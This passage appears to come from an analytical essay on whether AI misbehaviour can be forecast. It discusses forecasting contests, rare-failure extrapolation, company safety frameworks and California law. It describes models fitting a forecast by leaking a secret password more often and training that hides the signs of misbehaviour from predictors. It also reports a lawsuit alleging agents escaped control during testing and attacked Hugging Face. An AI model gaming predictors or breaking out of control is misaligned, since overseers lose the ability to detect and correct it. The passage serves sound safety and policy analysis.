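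A noise floor makes the "poor tools" explanation testable, because better tools could improve a best score that is far above the floor but not one that is close to it. Better tools also can't supply missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare cases. Even where better tools could help, a company deciding on a release now has to use the tools that already exist.

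One could also object that the standard is too high, because people trust ordinary software and one another without predicting every action. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that software engineers have long relied on averages such as the time between bugs. Bellot and colleagues note that people explain each other's behaviour through goals and beliefs, without knowing what is going on inside anyone's head. These are fair points against demanding a prediction for every reply, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that averages are no longer sufficient for general-purpose AI, because its tasks vary so much.

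The comparison with people also leaves out scale. A dishonest employee can do a limited amount of damage before someone notices, and most colleagues don't share the fault, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults. The comparison works best for an AI agent with an employee's limited permissions, a long record in the same job and a supervisor who can stop it.

### What a high ceiling would not justify

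A very good average score can hide the failures that matter most, because rare events have little effect on the Brier score. If a million prompts include ten on which a model always gives instructions for making a weapon, and the best team assigns each of these a risk of 2 per cent, the ten mistakes raise the team's score by less than 0.00001.

The hidden prompts may not include such cases. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million, but a service that handles a billion conversations should expect about 100 such failures.

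Even forecasting methods designed for rare failures can miss them. Schwarzer and Niekum used the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues to forecast, for real user prompts marked as toxic, the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60. They explain that such a forecast can fail badly when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

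A predictor can also become inaccurate because people use it. Suppose 1,000 kinds of prompt trigger misbehaviour in a model, and a published predictor finds 800 of them. The developer trains the model to behave well on everything the predictor flags. The model is now safer, but the predictor misses all 200 remaining triggers, and any alarm it raises is false. If the developer then reports that the predictor detects almost no remaining risk, that is misleading even though the training worked.

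Worse, training against a predictor can remove the signs of misbehaviour that the predictor relies on while the misbehaviour continues. Schwarzer and Niekum had to guard against a related danger when they trained models to make the models' failures easier to forecast accurately. In one experiment, a language model's instructions contained a password and told the model never to reveal it. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, used the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

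On new prompts, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. The worst-case risk fell about as much as it did with training aimed directly at lowering risk. But if the forecast is too high for some prompts, a model can also fit it by revealing the password more often on those prompts, which makes the model riskier. To discourage this, the researchers let each prompt influence the training only when the change would lower that prompt's risk.

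Their result suggests that a developer can deliberately raise a model's prediction ceiling, at least for one kind of failure. Challenge organisers should therefore keep some predictors and prompts secret from the developer. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the model had become more predictable in general or only to the published program.

### How long a result lasts

Williams and colleagues studied four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. The Fragile Families Challenge took five months. If a challenge on an AI model took as long, the company might replace the model twice before the results were published.

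Some results would still apply after a model is replaced. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so the old figures were still a fair guide for those. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. Giving a chatbot control of a user's computer would be such a change, because old conversations contain few situations in which it could misuse that control.

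The organiser could measure how fast a result goes out of date by running the winning programs, unchanged, on each new model. If the best program's R² is 0.30 on the original model, 0.27 on its successor and 0.08 on the one after, the second replacement changed something important, and a new contest is due. This takes far less work than holding a full contest for every release, though it doesn't show how well new programs could predict the new model.

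Slower releases would make each result useful for longer. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues on broader grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

### What companies and laws assume about foresight

Company frameworks mostly rely on measuring what a finished model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of capability. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers models that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach that level,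 and it ran more tests before deciding. The framework can therefore work even if nobody can predict a capability before training, provided the tests detect it in time. It also doesn't require anyone to predict when the model will misuse the capability.

OpenAI's policy proposals assume even less foresight. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends setting safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities change. That is reasonable when errors are recoverable, but learning from experience means some failures have to happen first. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes how OpenAI brings in outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with such access could register predictions before a release and check them afterwards.

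Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can change the chance of an AI disaster, unlike the odds of a dice roll. He says the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, all of which depend on finding problems in advance. He also wants limits on the speed of development, which would help even if some problems went unnoticed.

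California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to severe harm, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Three months is longer than the average gap between the OpenAI models that Williams and colleagues studied.

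The law also covers events that nobody foresaw. Its list of critical safety incidents, as given by the National Law Review, includes any loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, whether or not the developer could have expected it.

"Foreseeable" has a broader meaning in law than "predictable" has in a contest. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Huo (2026) reported on 16 November in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the Attorney General says that the company's models "do not behave predictably", yet calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true, because a company that tests models that are good at hacking, with reduced safeguards and in a flawed environment, can foresee that some agent may break out without knowing which agent, when, or whom it will attack. The Attorney General also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control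 of its agents over 80 times during testing. A court has yet to decide whether the company is liable.

A many-team challenge could provide evidence in such disputes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that liability should depend on whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the developer did not. If independent teams had predicted a type of failure from information the developer also had, the developer could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. A low score from the teams would be much weaker evidence in the developer's favour. Teams may be unable to predict which of a million prompts will make an agent break out, but a developer that knows some prompts will do so still has reason to guard against it.
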